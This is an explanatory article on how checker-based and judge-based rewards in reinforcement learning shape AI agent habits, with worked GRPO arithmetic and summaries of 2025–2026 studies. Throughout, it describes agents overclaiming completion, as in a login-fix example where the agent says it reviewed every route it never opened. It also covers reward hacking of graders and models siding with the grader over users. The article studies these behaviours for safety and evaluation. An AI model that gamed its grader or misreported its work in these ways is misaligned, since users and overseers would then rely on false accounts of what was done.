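# Habits that AI agents learn from judged rewards and from programmatic rewards

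## How agents are rewarded by checkers and by judges

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools to open files, run commands or search the web. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Developers train agents in part by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader can be a program, such as a test suite, or a second language model that reads the agent's work. Both kinds of grader can teach the agent to succeed more often, but they can also teach it habits that are separate from success. For example, an agent may learn to claim that a job is finished when it isn't, to write long reports, to recheck its work and retry what failed, or to search more or less widely for a solution.

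### The attempt and its record

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers who test agents, describes a typical task in which an agent must fix an application that lets people log in with an empty password. Suppose that users can log in through a website or a mobile app, each with its own code. The agent adds a line to the website's login code that rejects empty passwords, runs two tests, both of which pass, and writes to the user: "Fixed. I reviewed every login route, and none of them accepts an empty password any more." But it never opened the mobile code, and the mobile app still accepts empty passwords.

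The final report is the agent's closing message, which tells the user what it did. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt: the agent's messages, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. The state of the application after the agent stops is separate from both. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

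During training, the language model is called the policy, because the procedure treats it as a rule for choosing the next output given everything so far. The rule is probabilistic, so ten attempts at the login bug produce ten different trajectories. The grader gives each a number, and the procedure adjusts the model so that the outputs in better-scoring trajectories become more probable and those in worse-scoring ones less so. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate software through its screen, describes the typical reward as 1 on completion and 0 at every step before it, so one number covers all the decisions in an attempt of 50 to 200 steps. If a successful attempt happened to include a pointless second run of the tests, the update makes that more probable too. Over many attempts, these effects tend to average out for steps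 that made no difference to the score, but not for steps that the grader happened to favor.

Some developers use a simpler, related procedure. They collect many trajectories, throw away those that a grader scores low, and train a model to imitate the rest. The choice of grader matters here too, because it determines which trajectories the model imitates.

### What a checker can see

A programmatic reward is computed by code, called the checker. For the login bug, Anthropic's sketch has two tests, one that submits an empty password and one that submits no value. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real bug reports from Python projects, also uses tests, and a repair passes only if it makes the failing ones pass and breaks none of the existing ones.

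Other checkers look at the final state, or compare the agent's answer with it. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent build working copies of 149 websites, each with its own database, so that a program could look up the correct result for every task. In one task, the agent must sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio, by price and name the cheapest. The validation program runs the same search through the site's internals, gets "Reed-Hill Apartments", and checks that the agent's answer contains that string. Chae and colleagues then trained agents on the trajectories that passed.

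The reward in the login bug task depends only on what the website's code does with two inputs. It would be the same if the final report were completely candid or missing, and whether or not the mobile app had a hole, because the tests check neither the report nor the app. A part of the task that a checker does not test is called a blind spot.

Each checker has its own blind spots, and a developer can often write another check to cover them. Anthropic's sketch adds several: an automatic scan of the code for security faults, a search of the logs for a blocked login, and a requirement that the agent ran the tests. But each added check has its own drawbacks, as Mohammadi (2026) found in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated customer-support desk. Mohammadi copied correct runs, planted one fault in each copy, and ran a checker with eight rules on them. The checker caught every fault of four types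 and none of two others. One of these was an invented promise to the customer, which the checker missed because no rule checked the reply. The other was a wrong tool call. An extra rule about the required order of calls caught all 50 cases of it, but also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original checker had passed.

### What a judge can see

A judged reward comes from a language model, called the judge, which returns either a verdict or a score on a rubric. A rubric is a written list of criteria that the judge considers one by one. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2025), in *PentestJudge*, built rubrics for agents that practice breaking into computer networks. Each rubric is a tree whose branches end in yes-or-no questions. The judge answers every question with 0 or 1, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. With a rubric for the login bug, the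 judge might check whether the repair is readable, whether the agent looked at every login route, and whether the user could tell from the report what changed.

How well a judge can assess an agent's work depends on what the developer shows it. A judge that sees only the request and the final report cannot check the report against what the agent did. In Mohammadi's experiment, a mid-sized judge (14 billion parameters) read only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the fault-free originals exactly as often, so its flags did not help identify these faults. Over all the clean runs, it raised a false alarm in 33 of 100.

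The same model did far better when it was given the whole trajectory and told to check each step, flagging all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. Such a judge could notice that the agent in the login example never opened the mobile code, but it might not check the agent's report against that fact. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge rarely compared the reply with the record. It flagged one of four invented promises every time, and the other three in only one case out of 42. These results come from one small model on scripted runs, and a larger model may well read more carefully.

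Agent trajectories can be too long for some judges to process at once. Those in *PentestJudge* averaged 138 tool calls, so Caldwell and colleagues gave the judge search tools for navigating the record.

Even a complete trajectory contains only what the agent's tools returned. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes judges that see only the text they are given from judges that can gather more evidence by rereading files, querying a database or running the code again. The login trajectory shows that the agent skipped the mobile code, but not whether that code has the flaw. A judge with tools can find out by trying a blank password. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, examines the trajectory and also opens the files the agent delivered and looks at rendered images.

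*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much inspection helps judges by running the same ones with and without tools on 516 agent trajectories. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of accepted attempts that are good with the share of good attempts that the judge accepts. With tools, GPT-5 mini rose from 59 to 72 out of 100 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77, though scores at that level still mean many wrong verdicts. The largest gain was on PowerPoint tasks, where GPT-5 mini went from 45 to 76; a slide deck is hard to assess from a list of clicks.

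| Grader of the login repair | What it has to go on | The false claim of a full review | The hole in the mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tests | The website's response to two inputs | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Judge with the report only | The request and the closing message | Cannot detect it | Cannot detect it |
| Judge with the trajectory | Every message, tool call and result | Can detect it from the files opened | Can suspect it |
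| Judge with the trajectory and tools | The same, plus the application itself | Can detect it | Can confirm it by logging in |

Developers use judges despite these weaknesses and the higher cost because, for many tasks, nobody can write a program to check the result. Hu and colleagues use judges where the goal is too ambiguous for fixed rules. Anthropic gives the example of a research report, where the standard for being comprehensive or well-sourced depends on who asked and why. It advises using code where possible and a judge where necessary, and its login sketch uses both, with tests for the repair and a rubric for the quality of the code. Judges also select training data on live websites, whose databases a developer cannot query. *Fara-1.5* (2026), a project on computer-use agents, keeps a trajectory from such a site only if a judge gives it a rubric score of at least 0.8.

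### Accepting bad work and rejecting good work

Any grader can make two kinds of mistake. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, defines them by comparing the reward the designer intends, *r*, with the reward the grader gives, *s*, where each is either 0 or 1. The false positive rate, P(*s* = 1 | *r* = 0), is the share of bad work that the grader accepts. The false negative rate, P(*s* = 0 | *r* = 1), is the share of good work that it rejects. The login repair is a false positive because it passed both tests but left the mobile app open. A false negative would be a sound repair that fails because the tests expect different wording in an error message.

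The definition depends on what the designer intends to reward. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning is a false positive only if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. The same applies to honesty. If the mobile app had been safe all along, the tests would have correctly passed the repair, but the claim to have reviewed it would still have been untrue. That would be a grading error only if a truthful report was part of the task.

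*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) measured how often checkers and judges accept failed attempts or reject successful ones, using 1,302 attempts by web agents that human experts had labeled. Of the attempts that the benchmarks' own rules accepted, 83.8% had succeeded, but the rules accepted only 55.9% of all successful attempts. One rule rejected an agent's answer that the closest national park to Portland was Acadia National Park, because it accepted only the park's name with no other words. The judges tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting attempts that had failed. The most precise of the twelve, built on GPT-4o, accepted 83.1% of the successful attempts, but 30% of the attempts it accepted had failed. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim and passed the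 attempt.

These were models from early 2025, and the tendency does not always hold. Checkers can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to strictness. Human annotators found that the validators of Chae and colleagues decided correctly in 76% of cases, and the errors arose mostly because resetting a site could change the data behind the expected answer. Rigid checkers can also lower scores substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic reports a score of 95% with corrected grading and a less restrictive setup for the agent. Judges are less reliable on some questions than on others. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), automatic graders agreed with people less on whether an agent had worked properly than on whether it had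 reached the goal.

In training, a false negative withholds reward from good work, whereas a false positive rewards something other than doing the task. Gaming, or reward hacking, means raising the reward without doing the task better. An agent can game a checker by exploiting something it fails to test, and can game a judge by exploiting a stylistic preference, which is a tendency to score some feature of presentation higher when the work is no better.

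### Counting the four habits

To compare habits across rewards, researchers need quantities they can measure from a trajectory. For confident claims of completion, the natural unit is the overclaim, a statement in the final report that the agent's own trajectory contradicts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, counted overclaims by asking agents to review sets of files. A file counts as touched once a tool has returned at least one line found in no other file. If any file remains untouched, the run is an overclaim when the report claims a complete review, an admission when it admits the gap, and an omission when it doesn't mention the gap. The measure doesn't require guessing the agent's intent, and code computes the coverage, but a language model still has to determine what the report claims.

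*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) instead compares the agent's closing message with the final state. It defines a "false success" as a failed task whose last message asserts a completed action. It uses text patterns to separate messages that claim completion, with phrases such as "successfully" and "all set", from those that admit failure, with phrases such as "I cannot". Human readers agreed with the resulting labels in 91.5% of 200 cases. If an agent did everything it reports but failed the task without noticing, that counts as a false success but not as an overclaim.

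Measuring a report's length only requires counting words or tokens. Counting its claims takes more work, because someone has to split the text into statements that a reader could check. The login report has only 16 words but makes three claims: the bug is gone, the agent reviewed every route, and no route accepts an empty password. Both counts are useful because an agent that makes twice as many claims at the same accuracy also makes twice as many false ones.

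For agents, executed checks are a better measure of self-checking than phrases about checking, because an agent can write "let me double-check the mobile login" and never open the file. *SRPO* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on single-answer models, counts phrases such as "recheck" and "double check". *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) similarly counts "wait", "mistake" and related words, and a manual inspection found that 94% of the matches were real reconsideration. The models in both studies were only writing out solutions, so any checking took place in the text itself. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) applies a count of self-correction phrases to agents, alongside counts of turns and tool calls.

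*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) therefore counts test runs. It also counts the tool calls that follow an agent's last successful code change or last passing test, which gives a rough idea of how much late activity achieved nothing. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) separates runs of a project's own test suite from runs of throwaway scripts that the agent writes to reproduce a bug. It also marks expected failures. An agent that demonstrates the empty-password bug before fixing it causes a failure on purpose, which a simple count would include as a mistake.

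Retries can be hard to separate from breadth of search, which is the number of different approaches an agent tries, within one attempt or across repeated attempts. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) offers a workable way to distinguish them. An agent is repeating itself when the same tool fails with the same type of error for the same underlying reason. It has changed its approach when it adopts a tool or strategy that avoids the failure, and using the same tool again can still count as progress if the call has a new purpose. For example, three identical runs of a failing test are three tries at one approach. Moving the repair from the website's login form to a function that the website and the mobile app share would be a second approach. The rubrics of Caldwell and colleagues include a cruder version, a yes-or-no question about whether the agent tried several techniques before giving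 up.

Researchers often measure how much an agent's attempts vary indirectly, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Two agents that each succeed in half of all first attempts can have very different pass@10 scores. If one always solves the same half of the tasks, its pass@10 is 50%. If the other has a 50% chance on each attempt at every task, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. The higher score shows that the second agent's attempts vary in a useful way, but someone has to read the trajectories to learn whether it tried ten different ideas or repeated one that worked only some of the time.

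## What theory predicts about the habits each reward teaches

Developers often train agents by comparing several attempts at the same task and reinforcing the better ones. The comparison is simple arithmetic, so they can roughly predict before training which habits a given reward should make more common.

### Comparing attempts at one task

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used procedure of this kind. The policy attempts one task several times, often eight, and the grader scores each attempt. GRPO then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the attempt's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes everything the policy wrote in that attempt more probable, and a negative one makes it less probable. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change.

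If the grader only accepts or rejects, the advantage depends on a single quantity, the share *q* of the group that it accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, give the advantage of an accepted attempt in a group of eight as

√( 7(1 − *q*) / 8*q* ).

When the grader accepts one of the eight attempts, that attempt has an advantage of 2.47. When it accepts six, each of the six has an advantage of 0.54. A rejected attempt has an advantage of −√( 7*q* / (8(1 − *q*)) ), where *q* is the fraction of attempts accepted. This is −0.35 when the grader accepts one attempt and −1.62 when it accepts six. If the grader accepts all eight or none, the scores don't differ, so the group has no effect on the model.

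A success therefore has more influence on training where real successes are rare, and so does a bad answer that the grader wrongly accepts. Lyu and colleagues trained a small model to solve each math problem in a single answer, with other models as judges. Early in training, the judges that could be gamed accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on the hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on the easy ones.

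### Habits that the grader cannot see

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to fix the login bug. Four end with a confident report ("Fixed") and four with a hedged one ("This should work, but I'm not sure I found every case"). One attempt of each kind succeeds. A thorough checker accepts those two. A judge that reads only the reports accepts those two and two of the confident failures.

| Attempts | Number | Advantage of each under the checker | Advantage of each under the judge |
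|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, succeeded | 1 | +1.62 | +0.935 |
| Confident, failed, judge accepts | 2 | −0.54 | +0.935 |
| Confident, failed, judge rejects | 1 | −0.54 | −0.935 |
| Hedged, succeeded | 1 | +1.62 | +0.935 |
| Hedged, failed | 3 | −0.54 | −0.935 |
| **Sum for confident attempts** | 4 | 0 | +1.87 |
| **Sum for hedged attempts** | 4 | 0 | −1.87 |

Under the checker, the three confident failures cancel out the one confident success, and the hedged attempts cancel out in the same way, so the group has no net effect on the tone of the reports. Under the judge, the update makes confident reports more likely, even though the confident attempts succeeded no more often than the hedged ones.

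The same reasoning applies to any feature that some attempts have and others lack. The sum of advantages for attempts with the feature is proportional to the difference in average reward between attempts with and without it. If the reward does not directly depend on the feature, this difference can only come from a correlation between the feature and success. Training then reinforces the feature if it correlates with success, while the frequency of a feature unrelated to success drifts.

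If two of the eight attempts succeed at random, both successes will be confident in about one group out of five, and the confident attempts will then sum to +2.16. Both successes will be hedged in about as many groups, and the confident attempts will then sum to −2.16. These pushes cancel on average, but over a finite run the habit can still drift some way from where it started.

Confidence can be linked to success without any gaming. An agent that has just seen its tests pass has good reason to write confidently, and one whose tests keep failing has good reason to hedge. Suppose that three of the four confident attempts and one of the four hedged ones had really succeeded. The checker would then accept exactly the attempts that the careless judge accepted, and the confident attempts would again sum to +1.87. The update would favor confidence even though the checker cannot see the reports.

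Whether this makes the agent less honest depends on how it generalizes. Learning to report confidently after a success does no harm. After a failure, the checker gives the same score whatever the report says, so on average the reward doesn't push the agent toward or away from confidence. But the same network writes both kinds of report, so what it learns after successes can carry over to failures. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right end of the level, the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. An agent could similarly learn to sound confident and continue to do so after failures.

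*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measures the link with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful output has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. In the login example, the ratio is 1 when one confident attempt and one hedged attempt succeed, and 9 when three confident attempts and one hedged attempt succeed. In the paper's training runs on single-answer models, the higher the ratio was at the start, the earlier the model tended to exploit a judge that favored the feature.

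### True quality, bias and noise

A judge can also reward a feature directly. Wang, Hao and colleagues write the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The bias term covers whatever the judge likes or dislikes apart from quality, including its stylistic preferences. Noise is random variation between judgments.

GRPO compares attempts within a group, so a judge's bias matters only when it differs between those attempts. If a judge gives every attempt ten extra points, the agent learns nothing from the extra points. Likewise, a bias toward confident reports stops having any effect once every attempt ends confidently. Noise has no consistent direction, so it tends to cancel over many groups, but it also increases the standard deviation of the rewards within a group, which makes the advantages due to quality and bias smaller.

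Dividing by the standard deviation can greatly magnify a tiny bias. If eight attempts all deserve a score of 0.80 and a judge adds 0.02 to the four with confident reports, the standard deviation is only about 0.011. Each confident attempt then has an advantage of +0.935, and the four sum to +3.74, twice the push from the judge that wrongly accepted two failures. If the scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the sum falls to about 0.8. If the attempts differ so much in quality that the standard deviation is 0.4, it falls to about 0.1.

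When all eight attempts are equally good, a reliable accept-or-reject checker gives them the same score, so the group has no effect on training. A judge that gives finer scores still ranks them, but only by its bias and noise. Under such a judge, stylistic habits should therefore grow fastest on tasks where the attempts hardly differ in quality, either because the agent has mastered the task or because it never comes close to solving it. A judge that only accepts or rejects is less prone to this, since a small bias often won't change its verdict.

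Wang, Hao and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for cases where average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. Unwanted habits can spread without meeting that definition. In the controlled environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learned shortcuts such as overstating the correctness of their answers. Their normal performance score sometimes held steady or improved, so a rising success rate is poor evidence that an agent's reports remain honest.

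### Predictions for the four habits

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes every grader as compressing many features of behavior into one score, so quite different behaviors can earn the same reward. The table shows which way each reward should push each habit, and the reasons follow.

| Habit | Checker | Judge with the report only | Judge with the trajectory |
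|---|---|---|---|
| Confident claims | Drift, or grow if they accompany success | Grow, whether true or false | Grow, except where the judge catches a contradiction |
| Long reports | Mostly drift | Grow if the judge favors length or coverage | Grow less if the judge verifies each claim |
| Self-checking and retrying | Grow where they raise success | Grow as claims in the report | Grow as visible actions, useful or not |
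| Breadth of search | Grows within an attempt if it helps, may shrink across attempts | Shrinks once a report looks finished | Depends on the rubric |

**Confident claims.** Suppose a judge accepts 30% of a failed agent's false claims of success and 5% of its admissions of failure. Lyu and colleagues show that a pattern has a positive expected advantage only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's outputs overall. They write this advantage as (*f* − *q*₀) / √(*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)), where *f* is the judge's false positive rate for the pattern and *q*₀ is the share of all outputs that the judge accepts. For a weak agent with *q*₀ at 20%, a false claim has an expected advantage of +0.25, so false claims spread. For a stronger agent with *q*₀ at 40%, the expected advantage is −0.20, and real successes gradually displace the false claims. An honest admission does worse, at −0.71.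 The stronger agent would therefore fail less often, but a growing share of its remaining failures would end in a false claim.

A judge that sees the trajectory could reverse this by rejecting reports that contradict it. But it has to compare the two, and the step-by-step judge in Mohammadi's customer-support experiment seldom did. If the judge uses the trajectory only to assess the work, false claims about that work can spread much as they would under a judge that sees only the report.

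**Long reports.** With a checker, report length should mostly drift at random. Hard tasks may require longer reports and lead to more failures, but this doesn't create a link between length and failure within a group, because all eight attempts are at the same task. Checkers that search the answer for a string are an exception. If the expected string is the name of one apartment building, an answer that lists every building in town also passes, so the reward favors long lists.

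A judge can encourage longer reports even if it doesn't favor length itself. When a rubric has many criteria and none penalizes padding, every extra paragraph is another chance to satisfy one. A judge that verifies claims against the trajectory discourages length. If 5% of an agent's claims are false, the chance that a report contains at least one false claim is 14% with three claims and 64% with 20.

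Self-checking and retrying happen before the agent stops, so unlike the final report, they can change what the checker measures. Suppose four of eight attempts include an extra round of testing, and two of those succeed, while only one of the other four does. The advantages of the attempts with extra testing then sum to +0.97. If the extra checks never changed the outcome, the sum would be zero on average, and nothing would discourage them unless the agent had a limited number of steps. Checking also raises the reward only when it affects something the checker tests. For example, an agent gets no reward for opening the mobile code if the checker's two tests cover only the website.

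A judge that sees only the agent's report gives the same credit for "I checked every login route" whether or not the agent checked them. Real checking can lower the score if it reveals a problem that the agent then reports. A judge that also sees the trajectory can tell which checks the agent ran, but it may treat them as a sign of diligence and so also reward rerunning a test that has already passed. This account does not predict a single direction of change for self-correction, which has increased in some training runs and decreased in others.

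**Breadth of search.** Within one attempt, trying a second approach after the first fails is much like retrying, and a checker reinforces it if it leads to more successes. Across attempts, the same checker can reduce variety. Suppose approach A always solves 60% of the tasks, approach B always solves the other 40%, and the agent cannot tell in advance which kind of task it faces. An agent that picks between them at random succeeds half the time, and its pass@10 is 99.9%. Because A wins on more tasks, training favors it until B almost disappears. Average success then rises to 60%, but pass@10 falls to 60%.

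A report-only judge gives the agent little reason to continue once it can write a report that looks finished. The effect of a trajectory judge depends on its criteria. A rubric question about whether the agent tried several techniques, like the one in *PentestJudge*, would reinforce breadth, including perfunctory attempts that the agent never expected to work. A judge that gives higher scores to tidy records would instead penalize dead ends.

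### Starting points and varied training

How quickly a habit spreads depends on how common it already is. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model for coding and agent work, uses a version of the replicator equation to track a behavior's log-odds during GRPO. Biologists use this equation to model competing variants in a population. In its simplest form, if *p* is the share of attempts that show the habit and *a* is how much better those attempts score than the rest, each update changes the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by an amount proportional to *a*.

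If *a* stays constant, a habit that starts at 10% of attempts must gain 2.2 units of log-odds to reach 50%. One that starts at 1% must gain 4.6, and one that starts at 0.01% must gain 9.2. A habit that the agent never shows in training gains nothing, however well it would score. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, describes similar rich-get-richer dynamics. Frequency also mattered in experiments by Lyu and colleagues, where the flaw in the judge that the model exploited first could be predicted from how often the model produced each trick and how often the judge accepted it.

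In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), Teun van der Weij and six coauthors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research propose a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It treats a trait as something a model shows at a certain rate, and quantifies the training pressures that raise or lower that rate. They tested it on a range of training pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, similarly predicts that reward-seeking reasoning can come to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start.

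The replicator equation helps to explain why. Suppose that a run has 1,000 updates, split equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gains during 100 updates, while a strategy that works on all ten gains during 1,000. This assumes that the trick doesn't carry over to other tasks and that the general strategy helps about equally on each. For the four habits, this suggests that varied training with judges should favor confident closings and long reports over narrower tricks, because nearly every task ends with a report. Varied checkers have different blind spots, so a trick that exploits one blind spot should spread less easily than a general habit of working out what the tests examine.

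Evidence on reward-seeking itself is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught them that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after training on programmatic rewards, but did not find it.

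### Where the simple account may fail

The most serious complication is that agents bring habits from earlier training. Reflection AI reports that many behaviors were already present before reinforcement learning, which could then change them greatly. An agent whose final training stage rewarded only passing test suites might still write long, confident reports because an earlier stage used judged rewards, or because it imitated another model that wrote that way. Comparing two finished agents therefore reveals little about the effects of their last reward unless both started from the same policy.

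Search agents provide some direct evidence that the same reward can change different things in different agents. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) split control of a single search between a trained agent and its earlier version, assigning each of four roles to one or the other: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing queries and extracting the final answer. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, and testing all 16 combinations showed that better queries never explained more than 15% of the gain. Which roles improved depended partly on the starting model, for example on whether it already gave answers in a valid form.

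Inherited habits may also be hard to break. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove once a model had learned them. If a checker cannot read the final report, its reward does nothing directly to correct an agent's existing habit of overclaiming.

The way the training update is calculated can also create habits. Some versions of GRPO divide each attempt's update by the attempt's length, so each token in a failed attempt of 4,000 tokens is penalized only a quarter as much as each token in a failed attempt of 1,000 tokens. Long failures can therefore become more common even if no grader scores them higher. Among successful attempts, the same division favors short ones.

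A habit's advantage shrinks as the habit spreads. A trick that a judge accepts 60% of the time is well above average in a group of attempts with an average acceptance rate of 20%. Once nearly every attempt uses the trick, the average approaches 60% and the trick has almost no advantage left. A different trick can then spread only if the judge accepts it more than 60% of the time and the agent still tries it occasionally. Predictions based on the starting policy are therefore most reliable early in a run.

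## Training runs that compare the two rewards

The direct way to test these predictions is to train one starting policy twice, once with a checker's reward and once with a judge's, and count its habits after each run. Two projects from 2026 came close to this with agents. OpenThoughts-Agent counted several habits but changed the tasks along with the reward. Agent World Model kept the tasks the same but compared the agents by benchmark scores.

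### One starting model, two sources of tasks

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) comes from OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project on training data for agents. The researchers ran the same reinforcement learning recipe on eight sources of tasks. Every run started from the same model, a version of Qwen3-8B that had learned to fix bugs by imitating another model, GLM-4.7.

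The recipe used RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same task. With eight attempts per task and the same division by the standard deviation, RLOO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by 8/7, so the arithmetic of the previous section still applies. Each attempt had a 30-minute limit and scored zero if it ran out of time.

The paper describes habits in detail for two of the eight runs. The tasks in the test run came from pymethods2test, a set of competitive programming problems rewritten as single Python functions. The agent reads a description of about 200 words and writes a function, typically around 20 lines long, that must pass automatically generated unit tests. It never has to navigate a large project or edit several files. The tasks in the freelancer run came from llm-verifier-freelancer, which the paper describes only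 as a set of freelancer tasks "verified" by a language model.

The paper does not make clear how the freelancer run computed its reward. It describes the runs in general as using a binary reward that depends on whether every test gives the expected result, but it also calls this one the "LLM-verifier run", without naming a judge model or giving its instructions. A language model may have scored each attempt, or it may have vetted the tasks or written their tests beforehand, leaving ordinary code to do the scoring.

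The names suggest that a judge scored each attempt. The project's source for imitation training, which needs no grader, was called "freelancer", and the prefix "llm-verifier" appears only in the reinforcement learning version. A test script can call a language model and turn its verdict into a pass or a fail, which would reconcile the two descriptions. But it is unclear from the paper whether the judge read the final report, the trajectory or the finished files, and the predicted effects on habits depend on which it read. The comparison is between a run with a programmatic reward and one that probably used a judged reward.

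### Opposite changes in behavior

Raoof and colleagues measured the agent's behavior before and after each run. For the test run, they used 300 attempts at 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks before training and another 300 after. For the freelancer run, they appear to have used attempts at FinanceAgent-Terminal, a benchmark of questions about company filings.

| Measure | Test run | Freelancer run |
|---|---|---|
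| Self-correction phrases per attempt | 0.63 → 1.14 (+81%) | 19.7 → 8.0 (−59%) |
| Thinking tokens per attempt | 30.3 → 65.4 (+116%) | −42% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 31.3 → 40.9 (+31%) | −8% |
| Turns per attempt | 40.5 → 53.3 (+32%) | −7.8 turns (−11%) |
| Tokens in the whole conversation | 18,432 → 23,686 (+29%) | +1% |
| Average reward during training | 0.47, rising to 0.51, then falling to 0.14 | 0.54, rising to 0.73 |
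| Attempts that timed out in training | About 80% at the end | 18% to 36% throughout |

Some of these changes look larger as percentages than they are. The starting agent wrote about 4,250 tokens per attempt on SWE-bench, of which only 30 were thinking tokens, which are separate from its messages and commands. Training added 35 more, enough for a sentence or two. In the test run, self-correction phrases became more common partly because attempts became longer, and they rose by about 37% per turn. In the freelancer run, they fell by about 54% per turn, so shorter attempts explain little of the overall drop.

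Phrases are a weak measure of self-checking, and the tool-call counts don't separate calls that test the work from other calls. Tool errors give a rough idea of how productive the extra calls were. After the test run, the agent received 6.1 more tool responses per attempt. Almost half of these (2.9) were errors, which raised the share of errors from 31.6% to 35.8% of all responses, but the agent also made about three more successful calls per attempt.

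The starting agent seems to have had a different problem on the finance tasks, where it often got stuck repeating calls with malformed arguments. On one task, it took 113 turns and 55 tool calls before the freelancer run, and 12 turns and six calls after it. A drop in self-correction phrases may therefore mean that the agent made fewer mistakes to correct, rather than that it checked its work less.

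Raoof and colleagues also had GPT-5 read 30 pairs of attempts from each run, with each pair showing the same task attempted before and after training. GPT-5 preferred the trained agent in 25 pairs from the test run and 22 from the freelancer run. Its most common label was "more tool calls" for the test run (73% of pairs) and "fewer tool calls" for the freelancer run (53%), so it did not simply prefer longer or shorter records. In eight of the test run's 30 pairs, however, attempts became shorter or used fewer tools after training. That may be why the paper's main text describes the same agent's routine of exploring, patching and submitting as "compact", which is otherwise hard to reconcile with the counts.

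GPT-5 also labeled 47% of the test run's pairs as showing a different solution strategy. This label compares the agent before and after training. It doesn't show how many strategies the agent tries within one attempt, so the comparison has no real measure of how broadly the agent searches.

The average reward rose almost steadily in the freelancer run, but in the test run it hovered around 0.5, peaked near the 35th update and then collapsed. Near the end of the test run, the agent wrote far more reasoning, corrected itself more often and made fewer tool calls, and about four in five attempts ran out of time. Raoof and colleagues published a version of the agent from before the collapse, and the table shows that version's habits. They regard the collapse as an excess of the same tendency to explore.

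The test run improved performance on held-out benchmarks more than the freelancer run did. It raised the agent's success rate from 23.7% to 35.7% on the 100 SWE-bench tasks, and from 6.7% to 13.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. After the freelancer run, the agent scored 22.3% and 8.6%, both within the margin of error of the starting model's scores. The freelancer run raised the success rate on the finance benchmark from 17.3% to 22.4%, but with only 156 attempts, a difference of this size could easily be chance.

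The training reward was a poor guide to the SWE-bench score. In the test run, the reward rose by at most 0.04 while the score rose by 12 percentage points. In the freelancer run, the reward rose by 0.19 but the score did not increase. This could mean that the agent learned to please a judge, or that it got better at freelance jobs that have little in common with repairing Python projects. A reference score on the freelancer tasks would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't give one.

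### Twice as many declarations of completion

The agent declares that it has finished by calling a tool named mark_task_complete. In the test run, these calls rose from 1.9% to 3.0% of all tool calls, while total tool calls per attempt rose from 31.3 to 40.9. Multiplying the two gives about 0.6 declarations per attempt before training and 1.2 after.

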